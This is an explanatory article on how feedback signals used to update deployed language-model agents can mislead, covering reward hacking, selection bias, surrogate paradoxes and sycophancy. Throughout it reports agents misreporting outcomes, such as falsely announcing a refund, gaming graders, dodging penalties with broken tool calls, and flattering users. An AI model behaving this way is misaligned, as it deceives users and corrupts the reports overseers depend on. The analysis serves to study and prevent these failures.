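# Misleading feedback in deployed language-model agents: how reward signals drift and errors reinforce themselves

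## How does feedback change a deployed agent?

A language-model agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search, code execution or a booking system. Companies that run agents for the public record how users react to the work, including their ratings, their complaints, the edits they keep and the things they buy. Many also use these records to change the agent, sometimes within hours. This assumes that a user who seems satisfied got what they asked for, which is often true. When it is not, an update makes the agent better at whatever satisfied the user, and the next version can repeat the mistake with more data supporting it.

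Task success means that the agent did the user's task properly, as judged by the best available check. A feedback signal is any recorded reaction that someone treats as evidence of task success.

### One refund, from request to update

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's support agent that a $60 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing such systems, describes a similar case. The agent reads the refund policy, then calls separate tools to verify the customer's identity, process the refund and send a confirmation. The model reads the result of each call before choosing its next step, and writes a reply at the end. Anthropic calls the whole record of messages and tool calls the transcript, and distinguishes it from the outcome, which is the state of things afterwards. For example, a flight-booking agent can say in its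 last message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

Now suppose the refund call failed, but the agent told the customer she had been refunded. She cannot see the shop's payment system, so she types "ok thanks" and closes the window.

Intercom, whose agent Fin handles support for other businesses, charges $0.99 for each resolution, so it has to decide how to count such an ending. *Fin AI Agent outcomes* (Sher) sets out the rules. A resolution is "confirmed" if the customer replies affirmatively after Fin's last answer, and "assumed" if the customer leaves without asking for more help. A customer who leaves in frustration also counts as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person. Intercom reverses the resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, so the kettle buyer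 can still correct the record a week later, when no money has arrived. If she calls her bank instead, the failed refund stays in the log as a confirmed resolution.

The next step is updating the model. Intercom has announced that its own models will learn from successful conversations, Doyle (2025) describes training on de-identified logs of real Fin conversations, and VentureBeat reports that the company built its later training around resolution outcomes. Intercom may not use its billing rule for training, and may well use something stricter. Still, any rule of this kind has to rely on the evidence the customer left, and here the customer only typed two words and closed the window.

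A coding agent goes through the same stages. It reads files, edits them, runs the tests and reports back. The programmer then keeps the edit, changes it or throws it out.

### What each signal records

Feedback is explicit when a user gives it on purpose, as with a thumbs-up, and implicit when someone infers it from what the user does next. Most feedback companies collect is implicit because few users rate anything.

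| Signal | What the log actually holds | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | A score, from those users who chose to give one | Explicit |
| Correction | A message naming a fault or asking for a change | Explicit if it names the fault, otherwise implicit |
| Repeated request | The same request again, perhaps in new words | Implicit |
| Accepted edit | A keypress that inserts the suggested code | Implicit |
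| Surviving edit | Code still in the file after a set time | Implicit |
| Purchase | The item the shopper bought | Implicit |
| Judge verdict | A grade from an automated judge, a second language model that reviews the work | Neither, though the judge may be reading a user's reaction |

Small differences in how feedback is defined can change what it measures. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) distinguishes suggestions that programmers dismiss from those they ignore, and counts how many accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after 5 minutes. Acceptance shows that the code looked right at a glance, while survival for five minutes shows that the programmer has not undone it yet. Neither measure accounts for a bug that surfaces a month later.

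### Where the change is kept

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides updates into those that change the model and those that change the prompts, memory and tools around it. It describes model updates as slower but more stable, and the other updates as faster and easier to reverse. Separating memory from prompts also helps in tracing feedback, because an agent's memory can change automatically after every message, while a prompt or model version usually changes when a developer decides to change it.

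Weights are the numbers inside a language model that determine its responses, and training adjusts them. In reinforcement learning the model produces varied outputs, each output earns a number called the reward, and the update procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less so. Cursor, which makes a code editor, applies this to Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and is a simpler relative of a full agent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing a suggestion earns on average

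0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so it pays to show one only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher accept rate. That is a real gain for anyone who finds bad suggestions distracting. But p is the chance that a programmer presses a key, and correctness enters the formula only as far as programmers can spot it before pressing.

Fine-tuning on examples also changes the weights. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) used code-completion sessions from developers at Tencent Cloud. After a developer had moved on from a gap in a file, they took the code now in the gap, trimmed it to a suitable length, and used it as the answer the model should have given. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. They assume that professionals, who are responsible for their code, correct it until it is right. But developers leave in bugs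 they haven't noticed, so the paper's description of the resulting code as "irrefutable ground truth" is too strong. The ten-point gain is also a gain in acceptance, which does not directly measure whether the code is correct.

An agent's memory consists of stored records, rules or summaries that it retrieves for later tasks, while its weights stay unchanged. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps notes on a user's preferences, such as "use Python", and scores the user's next message by its keywords. Words like "thanks" or "continue" add up to 1 point, and words like "incorrect" or "redo" subtract 1. A good score makes notes like the ones just used more likely to be retrieved again, so the system can preserve a wrong note as easily as a right one. Since "redo" may be a complaint about the answer that is unrelated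 to the notes, the system also scales each update by a rough estimate of how much the notes were to blame. In tests with simulated users, removing that scaling made the stored profile drift badly.

Feedback also reaches an agent through people reading dashboards. In an A/B test, developers assign users at random to two variants and compare the metrics. According to OpenAI, Intercom compared models this way on resolution rate and customer satisfaction around the time it moved Fin from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1. Settings matter as much as models in these comparisons. When the Copilot team stopped its editor from repeating suggestions that the programmer had already ignored, dismissals per user fell by 22.40%. The model was unchanged, so the drop came from showing fewer repeats. The team judges each version on more than one metric, because a gain on one can hide a loss on another, and also tests candidates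 by hand.

### A user's next message as a training signal

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe the whole feedback loop in unusual detail in *OpenClaw-RL*. OpenClaw is a personal agent that works on the user's own computer. Their system hosts the model on a server, so each new request brings the user's reaction to the previous reply. An automated judge, whose instructions the paper quotes, reads the agent's output and that reaction and returns +1, −1 or 0.

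The instructions tell the judge to give +1 when the user moves on or says thanks, −1 when the user asks for a redo, rewords the request or wants something changed, and 0 when the reaction is ambiguous. The judge must not treat a request for a change as a neutral new task. It also scores the results of tool calls, counting a result without an error as good.

When a user's reaction contains more than a verdict, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge condenses it into a hint of one to three sentences. The training procedure adds the hint to the original prompt and computes the probabilities the same model would then have given to possible next words at each point in its earlier reply. It shifts the model towards those probabilities, so that the model later behaves more as it would have with the hint, even when the hint is absent. Training runs after every 16 samples, and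 the server switches to the new weights.

In the test of personal agents, another language model played three users working through school maths problems. A student wanted homework without tell-tale AI formatting such as bold text, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens (words or fragments of words), and a teacher wanted warm phrases. With all three sharing one model, the agent met their wishes from the opening message after 10.3 sessions on average, compared with 14.1 using scores alone and 29.7 using hints alone. The feedback loop worked quickly, but the test measured only whether the agent matched each user's stylistic preference, not whether its answers were correct.

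The judge's scoring template contains the agent's output and the reaction to it, but not the original request, and the judge does not inspect the user's files. In the kettle case, the failed refund call returns an error, so that step scores −1. The reply that falsely announces the refund scores +1 because the reaction is "ok thanks". If a user gets exactly the chart she asked for and then asks for it in blue, the agent's output scores −1.

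### Purchases as a training signal

A purchase needs much less interpretation. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) collected 7,001 sessions with Jingyan, the shopping agent of the Chinese retailer JD.com, that all ended in a purchase. They call these purchases explicit feedback, but they are implicit feedback in the usual sense, because shoppers buy things to have them, not to grade the agent.

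During training, the model sees the conversation and the candidate products and produces a ranked list. The reward depends on where the list places the item the shopper bought. With a single correct item, the reward is 1/log₂(rank + 1), which gives 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The reward is 0 if the item ranks below tenth and −1 if the answer is badly formatted. On sessions kept out of training, the model put the purchased item first 41% of the time, up from 27%.

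This reward is based on purchases, so nobody has to interpret messages such as "thanks". But sessions without a purchase contribute nothing to it, and a purchase doesn't show whether the shopper later returned the item. The 41% measures how well the agent predicts what people buy, which is close to, but not the same as, how well it serves them.

Zhang and colleagues add a second stage that learns from follow-up messages to recover some of what purchases miss, using a hint method related to the one in OpenClaw-RL. An automated judge then decides whether the revised replies deal with the user's complaint. In one example they present as a success, a shopper wanted only outfits that could arrive the same day. The original reply had offered, among others, a NASA MARVEL jacket set and a PLAYBOY hoodie set, both due the next day. The retrained agent listed the same two brands at the top and told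 the shopper it had filtered the list for same-day arrival. The judge marked the problem as solved, but the example includes no delivery date showing that these outfits could arrive that day.

### Why developers want the data anyway

Dong and colleagues argue that expert annotation is expensive and limited by what the annotators know. A deployed product, by contrast, generates reactions as people use it, and they come from real tasks. Tab alone handles over 400 million requests a day. The data is also current, because Jackson and colleagues need 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of Tab and gather the reactions for the next training step. Live use also avoids the need to simulate users. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, whose company trains its coding agent Composer on live reactions, point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than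 the person using it.

### Approval and success

How much harm a noisy signal does depends on two numbers. The true approval rate is the share of real successes that the signal marks as successes. The false approval rate is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. Take 100 invented tasks:

| | Signal approves | Signal does not approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent did the task properly | 63 | 7 | 70 |
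| Agent did not | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The true approval rate is 63/70, or 90%, and the false approval rate is 12/30, or 40%. A developer who sees only the bottom row would estimate a success rate of 75%, when the real rate is 70%. Training on the approved cases is more harmful than this five-point error, because 12 of the 75 are failures that the update will reinforce.

In general, if s is the share of tasks done properly, t the true approval rate and f the false one, the visible approval rate is

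a = s·t + (1 − s)·f.

An update can raise a by raising s, as intended, or by raising f. Suppose the agent's accounts of its failures become more convincing, so that f rises from 40% to 70%, while real successes fall from 70 tasks to 60. Approvals then rise seven points, to 54 + 28 = 82, even though ten more users didn't get what they asked for.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. In machine learning, it takes the form of reward hacking, where a model raises its reward in ways that do not achieve what the reward was meant to measure. In the Composer post, Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into needlessly small functions because a complexity metric scores them well. The model need not intend to cheat, since the update procedure strengthens whatever scored well, regardless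 of why. They also argue that live users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must produce a better model. That condition was not met in the case of the kettle buyer, who wanted $60, because the signal captured her thanks instead.

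## Why can feedback go along with success and still mislead?

The kettle buyer's "ok thanks" misled because it marked a failure as a success. Feedback can also mislead when every rating is correct. A rating records how one case turned out, but updating an agent means guessing how different behaviour would turn out across all its tasks. The ratings would show this directly if agents chose their behaviour at random and the users who left ratings were a random sample, but this is rarely the case.

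Four causal structures can make feedback misleading even when it correlates with success. A factor such as task difficulty can affect both what the agent does and how users react. Users may rate only some of the cases. The feedback may respond to a surface feature that usually accompanies good work. The agent's behaviour can also change the person who gives the rating.

### Quick answers on easy tasks

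Suppose an agent can either answer quickly or check its work first, for example by redoing a calculation. It handles 1,000 easy tasks and 1,000 hard ones, and mostly checks when a task looks hard, which is sensible. Users rate every answer, and every rating is correct.

| | Quick answers: successes | Checked answers: successes |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 720 of 800 (90%) | 190 of 200 (95%) |
| Hard tasks | 80 of 200 (40%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |
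| All tasks | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 630 of 1,000 (63%) |

Checking is better on easy tasks and on hard ones, yet quick answers lead by 17 points overall. Difficulty is a confounder here, meaning a factor that affects both the agent's behaviour and the feedback and so creates a misleading link between them. The quick answers went mostly to easy tasks, so their total mostly reflects how easy tasks go:

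quick: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

checked: 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 55% = 63%

A developer who trusted the bottom row and made the agent always answer quickly would lower overall success from 71.5% to 65%. Always checking would raise it to 75%.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson, who described it in 1951. In a well-known comparison of kidney stone treatments, open surgery succeeded more often than a closed procedure on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%), but less often overall (78% against 83%), because doctors used it mostly for large stones. Pooling data can also hide harm without reversing a comparison. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examined language models after training that targeted one kind of social bias. The other biases looked no worse when averaged over all contexts, but in ambiguous contexts the models had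 become significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

The reversal affects some kinds of update more than others. It misleads a developer who compares the two totals, and a rule in agent memory such as "users prefer quick answers" contains the same error. Fine-tuning on the approved answers may avoid the problem. On easy tasks, quick answers make up 80% of all answers and 79% of approved ones. On hard tasks, they make up 20% of all answers and 15% of approved ones. A model that imitates the approved answers and can tell easy tasks from hard ones therefore moves slightly towards checking on both.

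Reinforcement learning on the agent's own fresh attempts also favors the more successful behavior on average. For a given reward, the basic update takes a bigger step when the agent's choice was unlikely for that task. Each of the 200 checked answers on easy tasks therefore counts four times as much as each of the 800 quick ones, so the two groups carry equal weight and only the difference in their success rates affects the result. But this balance is reliable only over many samples. In a batch of 16, the size OpenClaw-RL uses, the update can depend more on which tasks happened to be easy than on what the agent did.

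### Adjusting for difficulty

If the log records difficulty, a developer can estimate what would happen if the agent always used behaviour b:

expected rating under b = Σₓ P(x) · E[R | b, x]

Here x is a kind of task, P(x) is its share of all tasks, and E[R | b, x] is the average rating R when the agent used b on that kind of task. With half the tasks easy and half hard, the formula gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65% for quick answers and 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 55% = 75% for checked ones. The pooled comparison replaces P(x) with P(x | b), the share of each kind of task among the answers that used b, so easy tasks get 80% of the weight in the quick column.

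The formula can give the wrong ranking even when most tasks are classified correctly. Suppose a classifier sorts the tasks into easy and hard, and gets one in ten wrong at random. The adjusted rates are then 72% for quick answers and 69% for checked ones, so the ranking is still backwards. This happens because, among the tasks labelled easy, 80 of the 260 checked answers belong to tasks that were really hard, compared with only 20 of the 740 quick ones.

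Other confounders are missing from the log. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that users often write the prompts whose answers they rate. In its example, medical experts ask about niche topics and get answers full of jargon, but they also tend to prefer jargon whatever the topic. A model trained on their ratings could learn that jargon is good in general. The user's goal can also be a confounder. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that some users praised models to coax them into harmful tasks.

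The formula also requires every behaviour to occur on every kind of task, a condition called overlap. If the agent had checked its work on every hard task, there would be no quick answers to hard tasks to average, and more of the same data wouldn't help. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated this problem with two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness. They trained three designs of reward model, a model that learns from preferences to score answers. When each group rated only its own type of prompt, all three designs fell just below 55% accuracy on the other group's type, where guessing would get 50%. All three did better when the training data mixed the groups and prompts more, and the two built to separate the prompt type from the rater's goal improved most.

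Adjusting for more variables can make the estimate of checking's benefit less accurate. Suppose the developer compares only conversations with the same number of follow-up questions. If checking works partly by preventing follow-ups, this comparison leaves out part of its benefit. The developer has to know which factors come before the agent's choice and which result from it, and can't determine this from the log alone.

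### Several attempts at the same task

Two attempts at the same task have the same difficulty, so difficulty cannot explain why one did better. Several popular training methods use this, including Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). As *Le Critique* (2026) describes it, the model produces K responses to one prompt, and the training procedure subtracts their average reward from each:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (R₁ + … + R_K)/K

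Responses with a positive A become more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The original version also divides by the spread of the rewards. In the invented example, the average success rate is 91% on easy tasks and 52% on hard ones. Subtracting those averages instead of the overall 71.5% changes the picture:

| | Success | Compared with all tasks | Compared with the same kind of task |
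|---|---|---|---|
| Quick, easy | 90% | +18.5 | −1 |
| Checked, easy | 95% | +23.5 | +4 |
| Quick, hard | 40% | −31.5 | −12 |
| Checked, hard | 55% | −16.5 | +3 |

In the last column, checking is above average on both kinds of task.

If all the attempts at a task get the same reward, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this is common even when the grading is correct. Small groups also give poor estimates of difficulty. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports a test on 50 maths problems that a model had solved once in eight attempts. When the model tried each problem 128 times, its success rate was below one in eight on 24 of them, so the rare correct answer to those problems had received too little credit in the group of eight.

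Feedback on agents can also mislead because their environment varies between attempts. One attempt can beat the others because its search tool happened to work. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) separates this kind of randomness, which includes failed tool calls and graders that flip their verdicts, from the randomness in the agent's own choices. The paper studies a design in which all attempts at a task share the same schedule of faults, but an agent's earlier actions can still change what it encounters later.

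In live use, the main obstacle is that the user needs the job done only once. The shop can't refund the same kettle eight times to see which conversation goes best, and a user "replies only to the draft that is shown" (*Collaborative Theory of Mind*, 2026). *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to get around this. Its agent works on files for a simulated user, who gives feedback on a single attempt. When the server is free, the agent retries the task in copies of the original workspace. The model grades these extra attempts itself, using criteria derived from the attempt that got feedback.

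Updates compare only the self-graded attempts with one another, because mixing in the user's scores could distort the comparison. In the reported tests, this improved the agent more than learning from single attempts did. The method removes task difficulty as a confounder, but updates now depend on the model's own grades, which can be biased in other ways. It also requires a task that can be copied, such as work on a folder of spreadsheets, so it can't be used for tasks like phoning an airline.

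### Ratings for only some cases

Suppose a support agent writes either plain or chatty replies, and both kinds succeed on 70% of tasks. Users who get a chatty reply rate it 30% of the time, whether or not the task succeeded. Users who get a plain reply also rate 30% of the failures, but only 5% of the successes, because once the problem is solved they have no reason to stay. Out of 1,000 plain replies, users rate 35 successes and 90 failures, so only 28% of the ratings are good, compared with 70% for chatty replies.

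The gap in this example appears because both the style of the reply and its success affect whether the user rates it. Looking only at rated cases creates a link between style and success that doesn't exist among all the cases. This is selection bias, and it occurs here even though there is no confounder and nobody gives a wrong rating.

Developers can introduce the same bias when they clean their data. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded training examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those examples never received a negative reward. Suppose a success receives a reward of 1 and a failure −1. A task with a 20% chance of success then has an average reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so Composer does better if the example is discarded.

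If an agent has 50 tasks with an 80% chance of success and 50 with a 20% chance, its expected success rate is 50%. If it makes a broken call on every hard task and those cases are excluded, the measured rate rises to 80%, while the real rate over all 100 tasks falls to 40%. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. They also had to change their reward when Composer began putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

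### Surface features that accompany good work

A coding agent that ends its report with "all tests pass" has usually run the tests. Developers who approve such reports will mostly be right, as long as the agent makes that claim only after running the tests. An update that raises approval can lead the agent to make the claim more often without running the tests more often. Approval depended on the claim even before the update, but the old data could not have shown this because the claim and passing tests nearly always occurred together.

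Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how much this kind of overlap between features matters. They took answers scored separately for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated preferences from a formula that weighted instruction-following three times as heavily as truthfulness. They trained reward models on data in which the two scores were correlated to different degrees, then tested the models on answers where a high score on one tended to go with a low score on the other. Accuracy was 64.5% when the scores were uncorrelated in training and 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9.

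On test answers that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary test on held-out data would have missed most of the damage. The correlation is 0.63 in the original public dataset, which makes this a realistic worry.

A user's thanks can also mislead. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained a small model to classify whether users were satisfied, based on their reactions. When tested on real reactions held back from training, the model classified about two thirds of them, and 94% of those classifications were on the right side. But it also classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full approval, with more than 90% confidence. People who say thanks usually got what they wanted, and the training data contained few examples of people being polite about a failure.

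Reward models have the same weakness. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models of human preference on pairs of answers built to isolate surface features, and the models disagreed with the majority of human raters 39.4% of the time. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how training makes this worse. Early on, high reward goes with good work, but as training pushes the language model towards outputs unlike those the reward was built on, superficial features come to dominate the score. So even if a check before training correctly finds that the reward tracks success, the reward may stop tracking it during training.

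### When the agent changes the person rating it

Suppose a programmer starts out reading every edit a coding agent proposes. She approves 95% of the good edits and, because she misses their faults, 40% of the bad ones. After weeks of mostly good edits, she reads less carefully and approves 90% of the bad ones. Meanwhile, an update has lowered the share of good edits from 90% to 87%. Her approval rate still rises, from 89.5% to about 94%.

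A user may approve more of an agent's edits even if they look no better than before, because she now judges them differently. Adjusting for task difficulty won't correct this, and comparing two attempts at the same task won't either if she has already stopped reading the edits. Even in a randomised test, the agent that made its users less careful would score higher if the test measured approval.

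An agent can also influence its rater within a single task, because the user often learns the result from the agent. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, a simulated customer could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether the job was done. The agent learned from cases in which a separate model judged the customer to be happy. That model classified the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the cases the agent learned from were failures for which the customer had thanked it. Kongsilp concludes that a reaction can't carry information the user never had. Judging reactions more accurately would therefore not have helped.

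### A better signal with worse results

Medical researchers met this problem long before language models existed. Drug trials that count deaths are slow, so researchers often measure a surrogate, something that changes sooner and goes along with the outcome. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes an approved drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, which are irregular heartbeats associated with death from heart disease. Trials after its approval found that the drug significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves a surrogate that goes along with better outcomes but makes the outcomes themselves worse.

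The same paradox appears in the 100 invented tasks used earlier to define the approval rates. An update raised approvals from 75 to 82 while real successes fell from 70 to 60. Before the update, 84% of approved tasks and 28% of unapproved tasks were real successes, compared with 66% and 33% afterwards. A developer who checked whether approval predicted success would have found that it did both before and after the update.

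In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter requirement for surrogates. Once the surrogate's value is known, the treatment a patient received should not help predict the outcome. For an agent, this means an approved answer from the new version should be as likely to be right as an approved answer from the old one. The invented update fails this requirement because only 66% of the new version's approved answers are right, compared with 84% of the old version's.

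According to *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026), a weaker condition is enough to rule out the paradox: the surrogate goes with better outcomes, the treatment improves the surrogate, and outcomes at each level of the surrogate are at least as good with the treatment as without it. But a developer can check the last part only by checking the true results of a sample of cases from both versions of the agent, which the feedback signal was supposed to make unnecessary.

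A signal that passes Prentice's test for one update may still fail for the next. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* notes that the test ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, so a surrogate can pass without any causal link between the treatment's effects on the two.

VanderWeele (2013), a widely cited paper on the paradox, showed that a positive association between surrogate and outcome does not guarantee that a treatment moves both in the same direction. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from it for judging a surrogate in advance, and they carry over to agents fairly well:

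- **Could the treatment harm the outcome directly, without going through the surrogate?** An agent that skips its checks replies faster, which users like, and makes more mistakes that they don't see.
- **Could the link between surrogate and outcome be due to confounding?** Easy tasks produce both good ratings and real success, so the two can go together even if a change that raises one does nothing for the other.
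- **Could the treatment affect the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate matters?** Suppose accountants approve a spreadsheet only when its figures are right, while casual users approve anything neat. A new layout wins 20 approvals from casual users but introduces errors that lose five from accountants. Approvals rise by 15, and five more spreadsheets are wrong.

Feedback is in one respect a weaker surrogate than those doctors use. Doctors often choose a surrogate through which they believe the treatment affects the outcome, as when a drug lengthens a patient's life by shrinking a tumour. A rating usually comes after the task has succeeded or failed, so it can't affect the result. An update can therefore raise ratings a lot without changing the success rate.

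### Random noise and systematic bias

Some errors in feedback, such as a user pressing the wrong button or a grader having a one-off glitch, are harmless if there is enough feedback. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random noise as error whose probability depends at most on whether the answer was right. An error is systematic if its probability also depends on the task or on other features of the answer, for example if the grader accepts any answer containing a certain word.

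Under random noise, the true approval rate t and the false approval rate f are the same for every behaviour. The difference in approval between two behaviours is then

difference in approval = (t − f) × difference in success.

The factor t − f is known as Youden's J, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) bases its account of noisy training on it. In theory, learning slows as J shrinks, stops when J is zero and reverses when J is negative. With t at 90% and f at 40%, J is 0.5, so the 15-point advantage of checking on hard tasks becomes a 7.5-point advantage in approval. Approval still favors checking, but it takes about four times as many ratings to see the difference clearly. Jackson and colleagues report that live feedback on Composer is noisy and needs large batches, the standard remedy for noise.

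Now suppose quick answers sound more confident, so users approve 60% of the failures among them but still 40% of the failures among checked answers. On hard tasks, approval is 72% for quick answers and 67.5% for checked ones. With 100 ratings of each, the 4.5-point gap is smaller than its standard error of about 6.5 points, so a careful developer would wait for more ratings. With 10,000 of each, the standard error falls to about 0.65 points, and the developer would be almost certain, wrongly, that quick answers succeed more often on hard tasks.

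Egashira and colleagues tested both kinds of error by training models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where the right answer is known. Moderate random noise delayed learning without much effect on final performance. A grader that rejected correct answers in a particular format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid that format. Graders that accepted wrong answers did more harm.

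When the grader accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model opened with the word and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but its progress stalled because nearly every answer earned full reward. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like code and made up the code's output. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". The share of wrong answers the grader accepted at the start did not predict these outcomes. Training can collapse even when that share is very low, if the model can easily learn to produce the wrong answers that the grader accepts.

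Researchers disagree about how harmless random noise is. Gupta and Joshi cite a model that reached 72% on a maths test after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, against 76% with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when 30% were flipped. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level, with measurable losses when 20–30% of the labels were wrong. But according to Gupta and Joshi, the wrong labels in that experiment were the model's own wrong answers, so training rewarded mistakes the model already tended to make. That is closer to bias than to noise, and closer to the feedback a deployed agent gets when users approve its plausible mistakes.

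## What do users reward besides good work?

Many users share preferences that bias their ratings, such as preferring agents that agree with them. An agent that learns from these ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was sycophantic. Users also reward agents for seeming to save time and for going along with requests the agents should refuse.

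### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either endorsed that person's actions or agreed with the forum, then rated it. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that was either sycophantic or not.

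In the live chats, participants rated the sycophantic model's replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to come back to it. They were also more convinced afterwards that they were right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, about 75% of those who got the non-sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got the sycophantic advice.

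Many participants described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". This suggests that users sometimes mistake flattery for honesty, so even a user who tries to reward honest advice can give a high rating to an agent that merely repeats her own view.

The experiments compared replies that endorsed the user with replies that disapproved. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral version because readers often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking criticism. It's also unclear whether people would reward an agent for flattering them more than it already does.

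In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed three versions of GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared them with a baseline version that had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer to a factual question, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. Then 200 people discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and another 198 used one to get comments on emails they had written.

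Participants found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and trusted it less than the baseline, but they did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the baseline. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality, so worse results don't seem to explain the objective version's lower ratings. Training on these ratings would push an objective agent towards the baseline, lowering its accuracy under pressure by about 22 points, but would do little to make it more sycophantic than the baseline. With only about 50 people per version in each study, though, Naveed and Fain could have missed modestly higher ratings for extra flattery.

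People may show a stronger preference for sycophancy when they can compare systems. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic system was the choice of 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Naveed and Fain's participants each used only one version, which may be why they did not favour the sycophantic versions over the baseline.

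### Why agreement feels like evidence

Even a perfectly rational user can be misled by an agreeable agent if she assumes that its examples are representative. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) models an assistant that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis h\*, instead of drawing them from the true process. The user compares h\* with an alternative h and updates by Bayes' rule, so each example d multiplies the odds of h\* by

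P(d | h\*) / P(d | h).

Suppose a hidden rule allows any whole number from 1 to 100, but the user suspects that it allows only even ones. She starts by thinking the two rules equally likely. Each even number has a 1 in 50 chance of being picked under her rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the true one, so each even example doubles the odds she gives her rule. After the assistant shows her five even examples, the odds are 32 to 1, and she is 97% sure of the wrong rule. If the assistant had picked five allowed numbers at random, there would have been a 31 in 32 chance of at least one odd number, which would have led her to drop her rule.

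All five examples were true, so checking them one by one would not have revealed the problem. In an experiment where people tried to work out a rule about numbers, those who used a GPT model with its default behaviour became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first and third rounds. Random examples that fit the true rule instead showed users numbers they did not expect. A user whom the agent has made more confident in her view has little reason to give it a bad rating.

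### Thumbs-up for conversations that could do harm

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk that a conversation would distort one of three things:

- **The user's beliefs**, for example if Claude confirmed a user's theory that the government was following him.
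- **The user's value judgements**, for example if she let Claude decide whether her partner was a bad person.
- **The user's actions**, for example if she had Claude write her messages to her partner and sent them unchanged.

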